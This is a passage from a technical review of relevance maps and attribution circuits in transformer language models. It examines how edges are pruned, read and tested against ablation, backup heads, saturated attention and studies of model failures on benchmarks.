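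These results are a reason to doubt that the discarded edges are just noise, although reproducing all the output probabilities is harder than explaining one logit difference, and ranking edges by relevance might work better than ranking them by vector size. Some weak components may also matter because they work together. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) gives the example of indirect object identification, where a threshold on attribution scores could remove the heads that suppress the repeated name.

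A pruned circuit can give the right answer without accurately reflecting how the model works. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) reports that graphs pruned to preserve a particular prediction, without an adversarial check on the discarded parts, often did the task much better than the real model, with some reaching nearly 100% accuracy. Presumably the pruning had removed parts that work against the right answer. Ranking edges by absolute relevance at least keeps the strong negative ones.

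The choice of threshold is also somewhat arbitrary. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) measured its effect on feature graphs for short factual prompts. Across three settings, only 2.5% of the edges appeared in every circuit, and 73% appeared in just one. Because each looser circuit contained the stricter ones, the 2.5% only means that the loosest circuit had 40 times as many edges as the strictest.

Parekh's nine other settings are a better test, because they combined strict limits on nodes with loose limits on edges and vice versa. On average, any two of the resulting circuits shared about a third of their combined edges. But the edges common to all nine accounted for 81% of the total absolute edge weight in Gemma-2-2B and 89% in Llama-3.2-1B. The strongest edges were therefore fairly stable, while much of the rest depended on the settings.

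For a given relevance map and a fixed cut-off for hidden states, raising the per-layer share only adds edges, so one can record the share at which each edge first appears in step 2. In the example, the edge of 2.5 appears at any share, the edge of −1.5 above 0.40, the two edges of 1 above 0.64, and the last edge above 0.96. The sliders in Microsoft's tool make it easy to see which edges appear and disappear.

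### What a figure should report

Published figures often involve further choices. Tan and colleagues left minor layers and weak edges out of the circuit in their main text to avoid clutter, and put a fuller version in an appendix. To let readers judge such choices, a figure or its caption should give:

- **Score:** the explained score and its value, with both tokens if it is contrastive.
- **Layers:** the source and target layers, and any layers left out of the drawing.
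- **Rule:** the exact backward rules, including how they treat attention.
- **Threshold:** the cut-off for hidden states, the pruning mode for edges and its setting.
- **Share kept:** the share of absolute relevance left between each pair of layers after the final step, which was 56% in the example.
- **Tokens excluded:** any tokens left out of the colour scaling or the graph, and how much relevance they had.

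## Reading a map, and what studies have found with it

Reading a relevance map starts with writing down the score it explains, including both tokens if the score is contrastive. If the score is "barking" minus "crying", positive relevance supports "barking" and negative relevance supports "crying". An edge's sign refers to this score, not to the state the edge enters, so an edge of −1.5 supports "crying" even if that state supports "barking" overall.

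A row gives the origins of a later state's credit, and a column gives the destinations of an earlier state's credit. In the three-position example, the rows were (0, 0, 0), (1, −1.5, 0) and (1, 0.25, 2.5). Here is what one can write about them:

| Observation | Sentence it supports |
|---|---|
| Row 3 is 1, 0.25 and 2.5 | Position 3 in the later layer has a relevance of 3.75, of which 1 traces back to position 1, 0.25 to position 2 and 2.5 to its own earlier state. |
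| Column 1 is 0, 1 and 1 | The earlier state at position 1 has a relevance of 2. Half goes to position 2 and half to position 3. |
| A(2,2) is −1.5 | What position 2 keeps from its own earlier state counts against the score. |
| A(3,1) is 1, in adjacent layers | A relevance of 1 moves from position 1 to position 3 in this layer's attention block. |
| A(3,1) is 1, in distant layers | A relevance of 1 gets from position 1 to position 3 somewhere between the layers, perhaps through position 2. |

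These sentences describe how the backward rules divide one score on one prompt. Predicting what would happen if position 1 held something else requires further assumptions, which the next two sections examine.

### Self-edges and distance between layers

A self-edge combines what a position carries forward in the residual stream, what the MLPs compute from it and what the position reads from itself through attention. It is often the largest entry in its row, so it helps to look at the other edges separately. They also explain why a position's relevance changes between two layers:

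change in relevance = edges in from other positions − edges out to other positions + row gap

This follows because the row and column sums both include the self-edge, which cancels when one is subtracted from the other. In the example, position 2's relevance rises by 0.75, from −1.25 to −0.5, because it receives 1 from position 1 and passes 0.25 to position 3.

Microsoft's tool shows, for each layer, how much of the flow stays in the residual stream and how much mixes between positions. Suzuki and colleagues make a similar distinction by drawing self-links in red and all other links in blue. In their score-free tables for one example sentence, links near the input mostly connect neighbouring tokens, while links from layer 9 onwards spread over the whole sentence.

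Comparing a map between distant layers with the maps between adjacent layers shows where credit moves. Suppose a map from layer 5 to layer 20 has an edge of 1.3 from "dog" to "from". If the adjacent-layer maps have only one large edge between these positions, from layer 11 to layer 12, the credit probably stays at "dog" until layer 11 and at "from" after that. If no adjacent-layer map has a large edge between them, the credit either goes through another position or crosses in small amounts over many layers.

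Relevance shifts to the last position on every prompt, so the shift itself isn't a finding. The layer where it happens is more informative, because from there on the score depends little on the other positions. LXT's developers traced relevance through Llama 3.1 8B for the prompt "I have 5 cats and 3 dogs. My cats love to play with my", which the model completes with "dogs". In the first layers, the start marker, "cats" and "dogs" all had relevance. In later layers, it was mostly at the last token, and the developers concluded that the model had settled on its prediction.

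When there are thousands of tokens, one can sum the edges between groups of positions, such as the instruction, the question and the answer so far. Positive and negative edges need separate sums, or they may cancel.

### "First" instead of "<<"

Tan and colleagues examine one failure of Qwen3-0.6B in detail. The prompt asks for two names for a new tonic, each in double angle brackets, and tells the model to repeat the request word for word before answering. The model repeats the request correctly but then writes "First", where Tan and colleagues say it should begin its answer with "<<".

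The explained score is the logit of "First" minus the logit of "<<". It equals 5.25, so the model gave "First" about 190 times the probability of "<<". In the input heat map, the word "First" in the prompt has a large positive relevance, while "<<" and "brackets" have substantial negative relevance. Tan and colleagues count this as a case that the heat map doesn't explain, because it offers little insight into why the positive relevance outweighs the negative.

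In the relevance circuit, relevance at "First" supports the error and relevance at "<<" counts against it. The two grow at a similar rate through the lower layers. At layer 16, the relevance at "<<" jumps from 6.72 to 14.0 in absolute value and overtakes that at "First". Tan and colleagues attribute the jump to relevance from earlier tokens, such as those in "brackets such as". "First" then makes large contributions to the last position at layers 18, 20 and 23, and "<<" does so at layers 22 and 24. The total from "First" is larger, so the model writes the wrong token.

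They conclude that the circuit reveals interactions between layers that a heat map can't show. The circuit does add information here, because the final score of 5.25 alone doesn't show that a single position had a relevance of 14 against it. Strong evidence for "<<" seems to have built up in the model by layer 16, and the contributions from "First" later outweighed it.

The explanation of the jump is harder to check. By the formula above, a rise of 7.28 means either that "<<" received that much more relevance from other positions than it passed on, or that part of the rise is a row gap. AttnLRP can produce such gaps, so distinguishing the two cases would require adding up the edges from "brackets such as" and the other tokens.

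Another possible explanation for the error, and a simpler one, is that after copying the request and the blank line that follows it in the prompt, the model went on to copy the next word, "First". Replacing "First" in the prompt with "Please" would be an easy test, since a model that was copying would then write "Please".

The choice of alternative is also debatable. The prompt specifies the keyword "brand" followed by the name in brackets, so a good answer could also start with "brand", and contrasting "First" with "brand" would give a different map.

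### Failures on four benchmarks

The "First" case comes from a wider study of 926 failures. Qwen3-0.6B produced most of them, and Qwen3-4B produced those on GAIA2, which tests agents on long tasks. The table shows how many of the failures Tan and colleagues could use.

| Benchmark | Task | Failures | Usable | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 265 | 20.8% | 54 |
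| GAIA2 | Acting as an agent | 300 | 17.0% | 12,374 |
| MATH | Mathematics | 91 | 40.7% | 116 |
| EvalPlus | Writing code | 270 | 19.6% | 169 |

Four language models proposed which token was the first wrong one in each answer, and people checked the proposals on which at least two models agreed. On the three benchmarks with published figures, at least two models picked the same token in 56% to 74% of cases and picked tokens within three places of each other in 87% to 89%.

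Finding a good alternative token was usually harder. The researchers excluded between 37% and 68% of failures because they couldn't find a token that would correct the answer. On EvalPlus, they excluded another 43% because they couldn't identify the first wrong token. The remaining cases are errors that changing one token can fix, so the results may not apply to errors that build up over several steps.

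The exact alternative seems to matter less. Tan and colleagues tried three other alternatives for each of 12 failures, and on average 7.5 of the ten tokens that most supported the error stayed the same.

Two annotators then judged whether the heat map, only the circuit, or neither explained each failure. On IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, the heat map was enough in most cases, so the circuit could help with only a minority. On MATH, many cases remained unexplained even with the circuit. The sample sizes in the agreement figures suggest that the annotators found some explanation for 18 of 21 cases on IFEval and 24 of 34 on EvalPlus, but only 5 of 16 on MATH.

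In one MATH failure, the model had written that 1.0175 to the power of 20 is about 1.4, and it preferred 0 to the correct 1 as the next digit. Tan and colleagues argue that explaining such errors requires tracing individual neurons, because their maps add up all the dimensions of a hidden state. This is plausible, because if MLPs do much of the arithmetic at one position, that arithmetic appears in the map only as a self-edge, which doesn't show what they computed.

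The most common pattern among the explained failures was too little relevance for tokens that should have mattered, such as "commas" in the Japanese itinerary prompt. Too much relevance for irrelevant tokens was also common on EvalPlus and GAIA2. In one coding task, the model had to list the even digits between a and b, which could come in either order. It wrote "range(a" instead of "range(min", and an earlier "(a" had high relevance. In Qwen3-8B, the same token contributed much less.

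The first pattern is a weak diagnosis by itself. The study includes only cases in which the wrong token won, so any evidence for the right token was always too weak in some sense. To decide that a particular word was underweighted, we need a standard for how much relevance it should have had. One possible standard is a larger model that gets the answer right.

The annotators also disagreed a lot at first. After discussing their definitions, they labelled a further set of EvalPlus cases:

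| Benchmark | Stage | Agreement on what explains the failure | Agreement on the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Before discussion | 71% of 21 | 39% of 18 |
| MATH | Before discussion | 50% of 16 | 40% of 5 |
| EvalPlus | Before discussion | 47% of 19 | 58% of 12 |
| EvalPlus | After discussion | 88% of 34 | 83% of 24 |

Both questions had three possible answers, so two people choosing evenly at random would agree a third of the time. Agreement on the first labels for patterns on IFEval and MATH was hardly higher. The improvement on EvalPlus shows that people can learn to apply the categories consistently, but not that the categories match the real causes. There are no agreement figures after discussion for MATH, where the method was least successful.

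Tan and colleagues also ran Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B on the IFEval failures of the 0.6B model. The larger models usually ranked the right token higher, and the instruction's relevance became clearly negative, which means it now supported the right token. Tan and colleagues take this as evidence that larger models improve for the right reasons. Total relevance tends to fall with the score it explains, so some of the shift is automatic. The change in the instruction's relevance is better evidence than the fall in the total, because that fall could have come entirely from other parts of the prompt.

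### How relevance changes with depth

Tan and colleagues studied how relevance builds up across the layers in 57 of the failures, from every benchmark except GAIA2. They describe these as all the usable cases, although their filtering rates imply about 145 for the three benchmarks. For the 23 cases that the heat map had left unexplained, they split the relevance of the prediction position into a contribution from the first token, a contribution from other tokens, and the remainder, "self bias".

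With the first token left out, the share of self bias fell from the 0.73 reported earlier to about half after layer 8. The first token's contribution, relative to the same total, rose from about 0.15 in the early layers to between 0.27 and 0.36 later. Tan and colleagues describe three phases, in which biases dominate early, the model integrates context in the middle layers, and biases grow again late. But the share of self bias is between 0.49 and 0.51 in both the middle and late layers, so the evidence for a separate middle phase is weak.

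The published numbers also don't fit the formula for self bias, which includes the self-edge. For one MATH failure of Qwen3-0.6B, the average contributions are −0.145 from the first token, 0.246 from other tokens and 0.118 from self bias. Under the formula, they should add up to the total relevance of 0.693, but their sum is 0.219. If the code left out the self-edge, as the description suggests, the self-edge could account for the missing 0.474. The numbers for three larger models don't add up either, so it is unclear which definition the 0.73 is based on.

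Tan and colleagues also suggest that failures explained by the heat map come from problems in the middle layers, while failures that need a circuit to explain them come from late biases. Their breakdown can't support this comparison because it covers only failures that the heat map didn't explain. It also includes no correct answers to compare with the failures.

They also found that the three contributions usually changed most between layers 20 and 26, and they recommend targeting the last six to eight layers to correct errors. However, the prediction position's relevance is many times larger in late layers than in early ones, so the largest absolute changes would tend to occur there anyway. Measuring each change relative to the relevance in its layer would be a fairer test.

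Sorting the 23 failures by how their relevance grew with depth gave three groups, one with only three cases. The groups had almost no relation to where the relevance came from, so Tan and colleagues doubt that such graphs can yet be used to sort failures into types automatically.

### Why models miss evidence in retrieved documents

*Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares wrong answers with correct ones, which is its main strength. Retrieval-augmented generation gives a model documents from a search along with the question, and models often answer wrongly even when the documents contain the answer. The study compared 500 correct and 500 wrong answers by Llama 3 8B on each of three sets of questions that require combining several passages.

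Guo and colleagues built feature graphs with transcoders, then added up the links between features at each pair of tokens. The result resembles a relevance circuit, though it freezes attention and approximates the MLPs. They described each graph with six numbers:

- the length of the longest directed path
- the average number of edges per node
- the share of possible edges that are present
- the share of node triples with no edges between them
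- the share of triples in which two nodes point to the third
- the highest PageRank, a score that is high for nodes to which other high-scoring nodes point

Graphs for correct answers had longer paths and more connections, and depended less on a single hub. They also had more activity in roughly layers 8 to 18. Guo and colleagues interpret this as deeper reasoning, and found similar differences in Qwen3 8B. But most of these numbers also depend on pruning and on the length of the prompt and answer, so ruling out a simpler explanation would require comparing graphs of similar size. The interpretation is also inconsistent, because the fifth measure counts places where information merges, but Guo and colleagues treat a high value as information spreading out when they discuss the results.

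A classifier was trained to recognise wrong answers from the graphs, using 500 graphs per dataset, and tested on another 500. Its accuracy was on average 11.5% higher than Llama's when Llama judged its own answers. This suggests that the graphs contain useful information, but the comparison favours the classifier, which learned from labelled examples. Comparing it with a classifier trained on the hidden states or the answer text would be a harder test.

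Next, Guo and colleagues gave the model 667 questions with both helpful and distracting passages. They summed the links between groups of tokens, much as one could sum blocks of a relevance map. Correct answers had more weight on links between tokens of the question, while wrong answers had more on links from the question to parts of the answer that matched the retrieved text. The differences began in the first eight layers, and Guo and colleagues conclude that the model relies on superficially matching text before it has understood the question.

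They tested this by changing the attention weights while the model was answering. In the lower layers, they multiplied attention within the question by 1.5 and attention to the retrieved text by 0.5. In the higher layers, they multiplied attention between the question and the generated answer by 1.5. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, a net gain of about 34 questions. In one case, the model was asked which role Tim McGraw played and gave the actor's own name. After the change, it gave the character's name.

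This goes further than most graph studies, and the gain fits their explanation. However, they made all three changes at once and tested them on the same 667 questions they had used to devise them. Testing on new questions, with a control that rescales attention to random groups of tokens, would show whether the diagnosis was responsible for the gain.

*Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a contrasting result. Diffusion language models refine a whole passage over many steps instead of writing it from left to right. The study gave them puzzles whose facts form a graph, and used a contrastive score to find which facts influenced the choice between the right and wrong options. The attribution picked out the facts on the correct path as well in 69 failures as in 286 successes. The model type and method differ from Guo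 and colleagues', so the results don't directly conflict. But an analyst who looked only at successes could easily have concluded that finding the right facts made the answers correct.

### Tracing whole chains of reasoning

A relevance map explains one output token, but a worked answer to a maths problem can contain hundreds. *GraphGhost* (Dai, Long and colleagues, 2025) builds a transcoder graph for the final answer token, then repeats this for each generated token that contributed, until everything has been traced back to the question. Merging these graphs produces a single graph of the whole chain from question to answer.

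They also merged the graphs of many problems into one graph per dataset, in which each node is a token at a particular layer. For example, every "the" at layer 20 shares one node, wherever it occurs, so this graph shows recurring patterns but not which position influenced which. They applied the method to five models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on problems in maths, logic and science. The most connected tokens were mostly spaces, full stops and "the".

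Dai and colleagues tested the graphs for single problems by keeping only the tokens that the graph marked as important and checking whether the model's answer stayed the same. The answer stayed the same more often than when they chose tokens at random or by the last layer's attention weights. Attention is a weak baseline, for the reasons given in the background section, and gradient methods or LRP would be a better comparison.

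For the dataset graphs, they set a node's hidden states to zero wherever its token appeared. In one example, muting "the" at layer 20 made the model switch from English to Chinese in the middle of an answer. In another, muting the full stop at layer 25 corrected a sum about crayons from 19 to 17. Muting "the" at layer 27 trapped the model in a loop. The table shows how often muting a single node changed the answer, averaged over nodes with high PageRank:

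| Model | Top 10 nodes | Next 10 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46% | 34% |
| Llama-8B | 28% | 25% |

The ranking is somewhat informative in the two small models and barely so in Llama. But common tokens would matter more under this test even if the graph were wrong, because muting them erases many hidden states at once. In all three models, the most influential node was the space in the last layer, and muting it changed 84% to 97% of answers. The model predicts the next token directly from the last layer's hidden state, so erasing that state after every space would disrupt the text regardless of the graph. Dai and colleagues warn against treating their graphs as definitive explanations. A fairer test would compare each node with a low-ranked token that is equally common in the same layer.

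## When an edge misstates an effect

Suppose a CP-LRP map has an edge of 1.3 from "dog" to "from". In the frozen model, removing what "dog" sends to "from" would lower the explained score by 1.3. In the real model, it could lower the score by much less or much more, or raise it.

### When either of two inputs is enough

Suppose y = min(1, a + b) and a = b = 1. The sum is 2, which exceeds the cap of 1, so both derivatives are zero and gradient times input assigns zero relevance to each input. An LRP rule that treats the cap like an activation function holds its multiplier fixed at ½ and assigns 0.5 to each.

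| Inputs set to zero | Actual fall in y | Fall predicted by gradient times input | Fall predicted by LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| a only | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| b only | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| a and b | 1 | 0 | 1 |

LRP's scores match the effect of removing both inputs but not the effect of removing one, while gradient times input matches only the effect of removing one. No pair of additive scores can match all three rows, because removing either input alone changes y by 0 and removing both changes it by 1. Redundancy can also be partial. With a = b = 0.7, removing one input lowers y by 0.3, but LRP still gives each input 0.5.

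Language models behave like this fairly often. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they removed one attention layer, another compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so might be expected to encourage backups. Researchers call the effect self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured it for single attention heads in Pythia-1B over a million tokens. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete, so removing one still changed the logits a little.

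The best-studied case is indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, where three heads copy the right name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changes the right name's lead over the wrong name, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads make up for the loss. Removing the three heads together with the backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

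A relevance map can miss a backup head entirely. If a head adds nothing to the residual stream in the original run, any rule that multiplies by the activation gives it zero relevance. Gong and colleagues also prove that a dormant backup head can have the same activation, derivative and removal effect as a head that does nothing, so no score based only on those quantities can distinguish the two.

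They solve this by measuring how much the effect of removing each head grows once the three name-copying heads are gone. With this score, a randomly chosen backup head outranked a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model. A gradient-based score did almost as well when they computed it with and without the three heads and took the difference. For relevance maps, it would probably also help to remove a suspected source, recompute the map and look for edges that have grown.

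Not every behaviour has a strong backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) searched four models for animacy circuits, which distinguish living from non-living things, then removed those circuits and searched again. It found no compact replacement in any of the models, although the search could have missed a backup spread over many more connections.

### Backups or counterweights?

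Some of what looks like backup may come from a part of the model that was already counteracting the heads before their removal. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair in the name task to two "negative heads", at least one of which lowers the logit of whatever token the model is about to predict. Removing the name-copying heads leaves less to suppress, so the correct name regains some of its lead.

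In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that this explains self-repair in general. They gave four models statements to judge as true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried about half of the verdict. They weakened this signal in steps and then reversed it, instead of deleting it. Of the 81 later components they tested, 68 changed their contribution roughly in a straight line as the signal changed, and 52 of those opposed it. The contribution of a backup that switched on only after damage would have stayed flat and then jumped. The relationship stayed roughly linear between the neurons' values for a true statement and its false counterpart, but not far beyond them.

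Whether a relevance map misstates the effect depends on which account is right. Suppose a hidden state adds 3 to the score directly, and a later neuron subtracts half of that contribution. Removing the state lowers the score by 1.5. A backward pass through the neuron also gives 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, so a counterweight of this kind causes no error. A backup that switches on when the state is removed does cause an error. The negative heads also cause an error if the backward rules freeze attention, because the name-copying heads affect how much the negative heads attend to the names.

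### Effects that gradients miss

A weak edge can also have a large effect when removed. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) identifies two main causes of this problem in attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate patching effects.

An edge computed from gradients can understate an effect when attention is saturated. Suppose a head reads two positions with values 1 and 0, and its softmax inputs are 5 and 0. The first position gets a weight of 0.993. If a patch changes the 5 to −5, the weight drops to 0.007 and the head's output falls by 0.99. But the softmax has a slope of only 0.0066 at the original input, so the gradient predicts a fall of 0.07. To fix this, Kramár and colleagues recompute the attention weights exactly for each changed query or key, and use the gradient only for the rest of the model. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two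 runs of the model.

The other cause is near-cancellation between a component's direct effect and its effect through later layers. If the direct effect is 5 and the effect through later layers is −4.5, the total is 0.5. A 10% error that turns −4.5 into −4.95 shrinks the estimated total to 0.05. A proposed remedy is to repeat the backward pass, each time removing the gradient through a different layer, and average the absolute values of the resulting estimates.

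AttnLRP, unlike CP-LRP, relies on the same softmax slope, so it should have the first problem too.

Attention can hide an effect even when no weight is close to 1. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, give the example of three positions with weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values 1, 1 and 0. The head's output is 1. Blocking attention to the first position moves its weight to the second, which has the same value, so the output stays at 1. Blocking both brings it down to 0. The derivative of the score with respect to the softmax input x_j shows why gradients miss this:

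∂score/∂x_j = a_j · Σ_k a_k·(g_j − g_k)

Here a_k is the attention weight on position k and g_k is the derivative of the score with respect to that weight. If all the positions with substantial weights are equally useful, the differences are zero and so is the derivative. Edin and colleagues found such cases in every input they checked, with an average of between 65 and 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. The counts depend on thresholds they chose to keep the set of examples manageable.

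In the same example, CP-LRP gives 0.5 to each of the first two positions. This correctly predicts the effect of setting the first position's value to zero while keeping the attention weights, which lowers the output to 0.5, but it is wrong about the effect of blocking attention to that position. A prediction about removing an edge therefore needs to specify how the edge is removed.

Edin and colleagues flatten the softmax during the backward pass to estimate the effect of changing several attention scores at once. Their method had the highest average score on a circuit-finding benchmark among methods with a full set of results. But in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) found that it did worse than ordinary attribution patching at predicting the effects of patching single components on 12 of 13 tasks. These results are compatible because a method can estimate joint effects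 well without accurately predicting the effect of each single change. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that the right method depends on the causal question, and that it is hard to know which attention scores in deep layers a change would affect.

Ordinary attribution patching wasn't very accurate either. For the five components with the largest true effects, its average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects, depending on the model and task. Zhang and Wang trace most of this error to how later layers respond to a change, rather than to the shape of the function at the changed component. In GPT-2, a head that detects repeated names ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by the estimate, which was 4.4 times too small. Adding the second-order term to the estimate moved the head up to 12th.

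### What frozen attention leaves out

If an attention head gives a weight of 0.5 to each of two positions, with values 1 and 0, its output is 0.5, and CP-LRP assigns all of it to the first position. Deleting the second position raises the first position's weight to 1 and doubles the output. The second position had zero relevance, but it was halving the output by taking attention away from the first.

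AttnLRP can assign relevance to the second position's key, but that relevance is unreliable because adding the same number to both softmax inputs changes it without changing the attention weights. The key's relevance is −0.125 when both inputs are 2 and 0 when both are 0. When both are −2, it is 0.125, which has the wrong sign.

More generally, an edge shows what attention moved, but usually not why the head attended to that position. Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic illustrate this with a multiple-choice question that Claude 3.5 Haiku answered correctly. It asked when World War II ended and offered (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The attribution graph had a direct edge from the "B" in the list to the output "B". That edge would be there however the model arrived at B, so it doesn't show how the model picked the correct option.

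Their method explains the attention score, the number that goes into the softmax. For one head, this is a product of the hidden state at the position doing the reading (the query side) and the hidden state at the position it reads (the key side):

score = x_queryᵀ · W · x_key

Each head has a fixed matrix W. The researchers write both hidden states as sums of features using sparse autoencoders, networks trained to split a hidden state into a small number of active features. Multiplying out the product expresses the score as a sum with one term for every pair of features, plus terms for biases and for whatever the autoencoders failed to capture.

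Suppose the query side consists of a bias and a feature for "a multiple-choice answer is needed", and the key side of features for "correct answer" and "year". The four terms might be:

| Query side | "Correct answer" | "Year" |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| "Multiple-choice answer needed" | 2.5 | 0.1 |

In this invented example, the score is 4.2, and about 60% of it comes from one pair of features. The example resembles what Kamath and colleagues found. The relevant heads tended to attend to correct answers in general, and did so more strongly when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. The researchers tested this by suppressing the "correct answer" features on option B and adding them to option A or C, and they regard the results as confirming the mechanism.

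They also record how much each head contributes to each edge, so a reader knows which attention scores to examine. To keep this feasible, they draw edges only between adjacent layers, because the number of possible sequences of heads grows exponentially with the number of layers crossed. Splitting an edge by head doesn't require trained features. In a CP-LRP map between adjacent layers, any edge between two different positions is a sum of one contribution per head, so one could split it the same way.

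Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, strong edges ran from the word "banana". The heads that carried these edges explained the different answers, but the features at the edges' source didn't. One set of heads attended to "banana" when the colour matched, and another set attended to it when the colour didn't match. In the yellow prompt, Kamath and colleagues weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one, only in the queries of these heads, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". They found no clear evidence that the model recalls the colour of a banana and compares it with the colour in the question, though someone looking only at the edges could have concluded that it does.

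Self-repair also appeared in these experiments. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Suppressing "name of an aunt or uncle" features in the keys at "Sally" made the model predict generic aunt names instead, but the researchers had to do this in roughly 3% to 10% of all heads. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, suppressing the features in fewer than half as many heads was enough. They suspect that without freezing, later heads start attending to "Sally" to compensate.

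The method explains the score at each position, but the attention weight depends on how that score compares with all the others. This matters for the two-position example because a position can lose attention when its own score is low or when another score is high. The method provides the scores at every position, but people still have to look for the important competitors by hand. It also can't explain what its features fail to capture. In the multiple-choice case, error nodes hid most of what produced the "correct answer" features.

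### Changing the question

An edge's value can also change with the output we choose to explain, even if the model stays the same. Suppose the edge from "stop" contributes 2.0 to the logit of "barking", 0.6 to "walking" and 2.1 to "crying". The edge's value is 1.4 if we explain "barking" minus "walking", but −0.1 if we explain "barking" minus "crying". Both values are correct, but "stop" matters a lot only in the first comparison.

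When Tan and colleagues changed the alternative in 12 failures, about 7.5 of the top ten input tokens stayed the same. Two random sets of ten tokens from a 54-token prompt would share about two.

But some overlap is automatic, since every comparison includes the logit of the wrong token. The check also covers only tokens that support the error. Tokens that support the alternative would probably change more, because the alternative has changed. Finally, the check counts input tokens rather than edges. A token could stay in the top ten while its relevance took a different route through the layers, so a circuit-based explanation might be less stable than one based on a heat map.

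Relevance also depends on the reference point. Gradient times input compares each hidden state with a vector of zeros, which the model is unlikely ever to produce. Suppose one entry of a hidden state is 3 and the score rises by 2 for each unit of it. Its relevance is 3 × 2 = 6. Its contribution is 0.2 relative to a typical value of 2.9, and −4 relative to a value of 5 from another prompt. The function is linear here, so all three figures are exact and differ only because they use different reference points.

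Removing a component can change it more than the word "removing" suggests. Ahmad and colleagues place each intervention on a scale where 1 is the component's original value, −1 is its value on the matching prompt with the opposite answer, and 0 is halfway between them. If a neuron is at 4 for a true statement and 1 for its false counterpart, setting it to zero puts it at −1.67 on this scale, past its value for the false statement. Setting it to a dataset average of 2 puts it at −0.33. The two methods could therefore give different results for the same edge.

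If a matched prompt is available, one can build the reference into the map, as *RelP* does for single activations. In the last step of the edge calculation, one would multiply by the difference between the two prompts' hidden states:

A′(j,i) = [h_s(i) − h′_s(i)] · ∂[h_t(j)·g(j)] / ∂h_s(i)

where h′_s(i) is the hidden state at the same position in the other prompt. Anything the two prompts share then drops out, including a start marker whose hidden state is identical in both. But the edges no longer divide up the original score. They estimate how it would change if the hidden states came from the other prompt.

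### When a ranking is enough

Relevance can be useful without predicting the effect of every intervention, which it was never meant to do. With attention frozen, it exactly describes a linearised model, apart from biases, and that model is often close enough to the real one to show where to look. *RelP* compared LRP's estimates with the effects measured by patching and found that they agreed at least moderately well in all eight models.

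A ranking can also be useful when the individual estimates are poor. In the name task, ordinary attribution patching placed 95% of the 20 most important GPT-2 heads in its top 20, despite badly underestimating one of them. Kramár and colleagues recommend patching the components with the largest estimates first, then patching random groups of the rest to check how much the estimates may have missed. Patching everything is often impossible. For example, a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test.

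A few exact measurements can also improve the remaining estimates. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the error in a GPT-2 example, and that errors on a single prompt tended to have the same sign. They therefore measured a sample of components exactly, took the median error and added it to every estimate they hadn't checked. In Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to check only the largest estimates. Nobody seems to have tried this on the edges of a relevance map, but the procedure would be the same.

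A ranking is therefore enough for choosing what to test next, or when a wrong guess does little harm. Tan and colleagues suggest using the most relevant tokens to decide which part of a prompt to rewrite, where a mistake only means trying again. A ranking isn't enough to support claims about the size of an effect, or that a word made no difference, because a low score may only mean that the method missed the word's effect.

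Testing edges one at a time can wrongly rule out redundant ones, even when the ranking is good. In the example with min(1, a + b), LRP correctly lists both inputs. Removing either one alone doesn't change the output, so someone who tested them separately would dismiss both, although together they account for the whole output. If two strong edges seem to carry the same information, it is worth removing them together before dismissing either.

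## When edges are joined into paths

Readers who follow the arrows in a relevance circuit can infer a path that information did not take. Suppose one strong edge runs from "brackets" to "<<" and another from "<<" to the last position. Both edges can be accurate even if information did not go from "brackets" through "<<" to the output, because the second edge may carry something that "<<" got from elsewhere.

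Models do relay information in this way. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) patched hidden states in Llama-2-7B at words that span several tokens, and found that information about the earlier tokens reached the last token through the ones in between. In three-token words, a difference in the middle token reached the last token in about two fewer layers than a difference in the first. Two strong edges that meet at one position are much weaker evidence of a relay than the patching that revealed these.

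### What a hidden state contains

A node's label, such as "commas" at layer 16, only identifies its position. By that layer, attention has probably added information from earlier words, such as "not" and "allowed", to the representation at that position.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues measured this mixing in BERT-base in *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019). They computed how strongly each hidden state responds to a small change in each input token and expressed the results as shares.

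| After layer | Median share of the position's own token | States in which another token has a larger share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

The inputs averaged 58 tokens, so an even split of the sensitivity would give each token less than 2%. A position's own token therefore stays important, but the last layer is mostly sensitive to other tokens. These numbers come from a model that reads in both directions. For a decoder, *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) found that hidden states in Llama 3.2-1B hold more information as more tokens precede them, up to a limit that deeper layers reach after more tokens.

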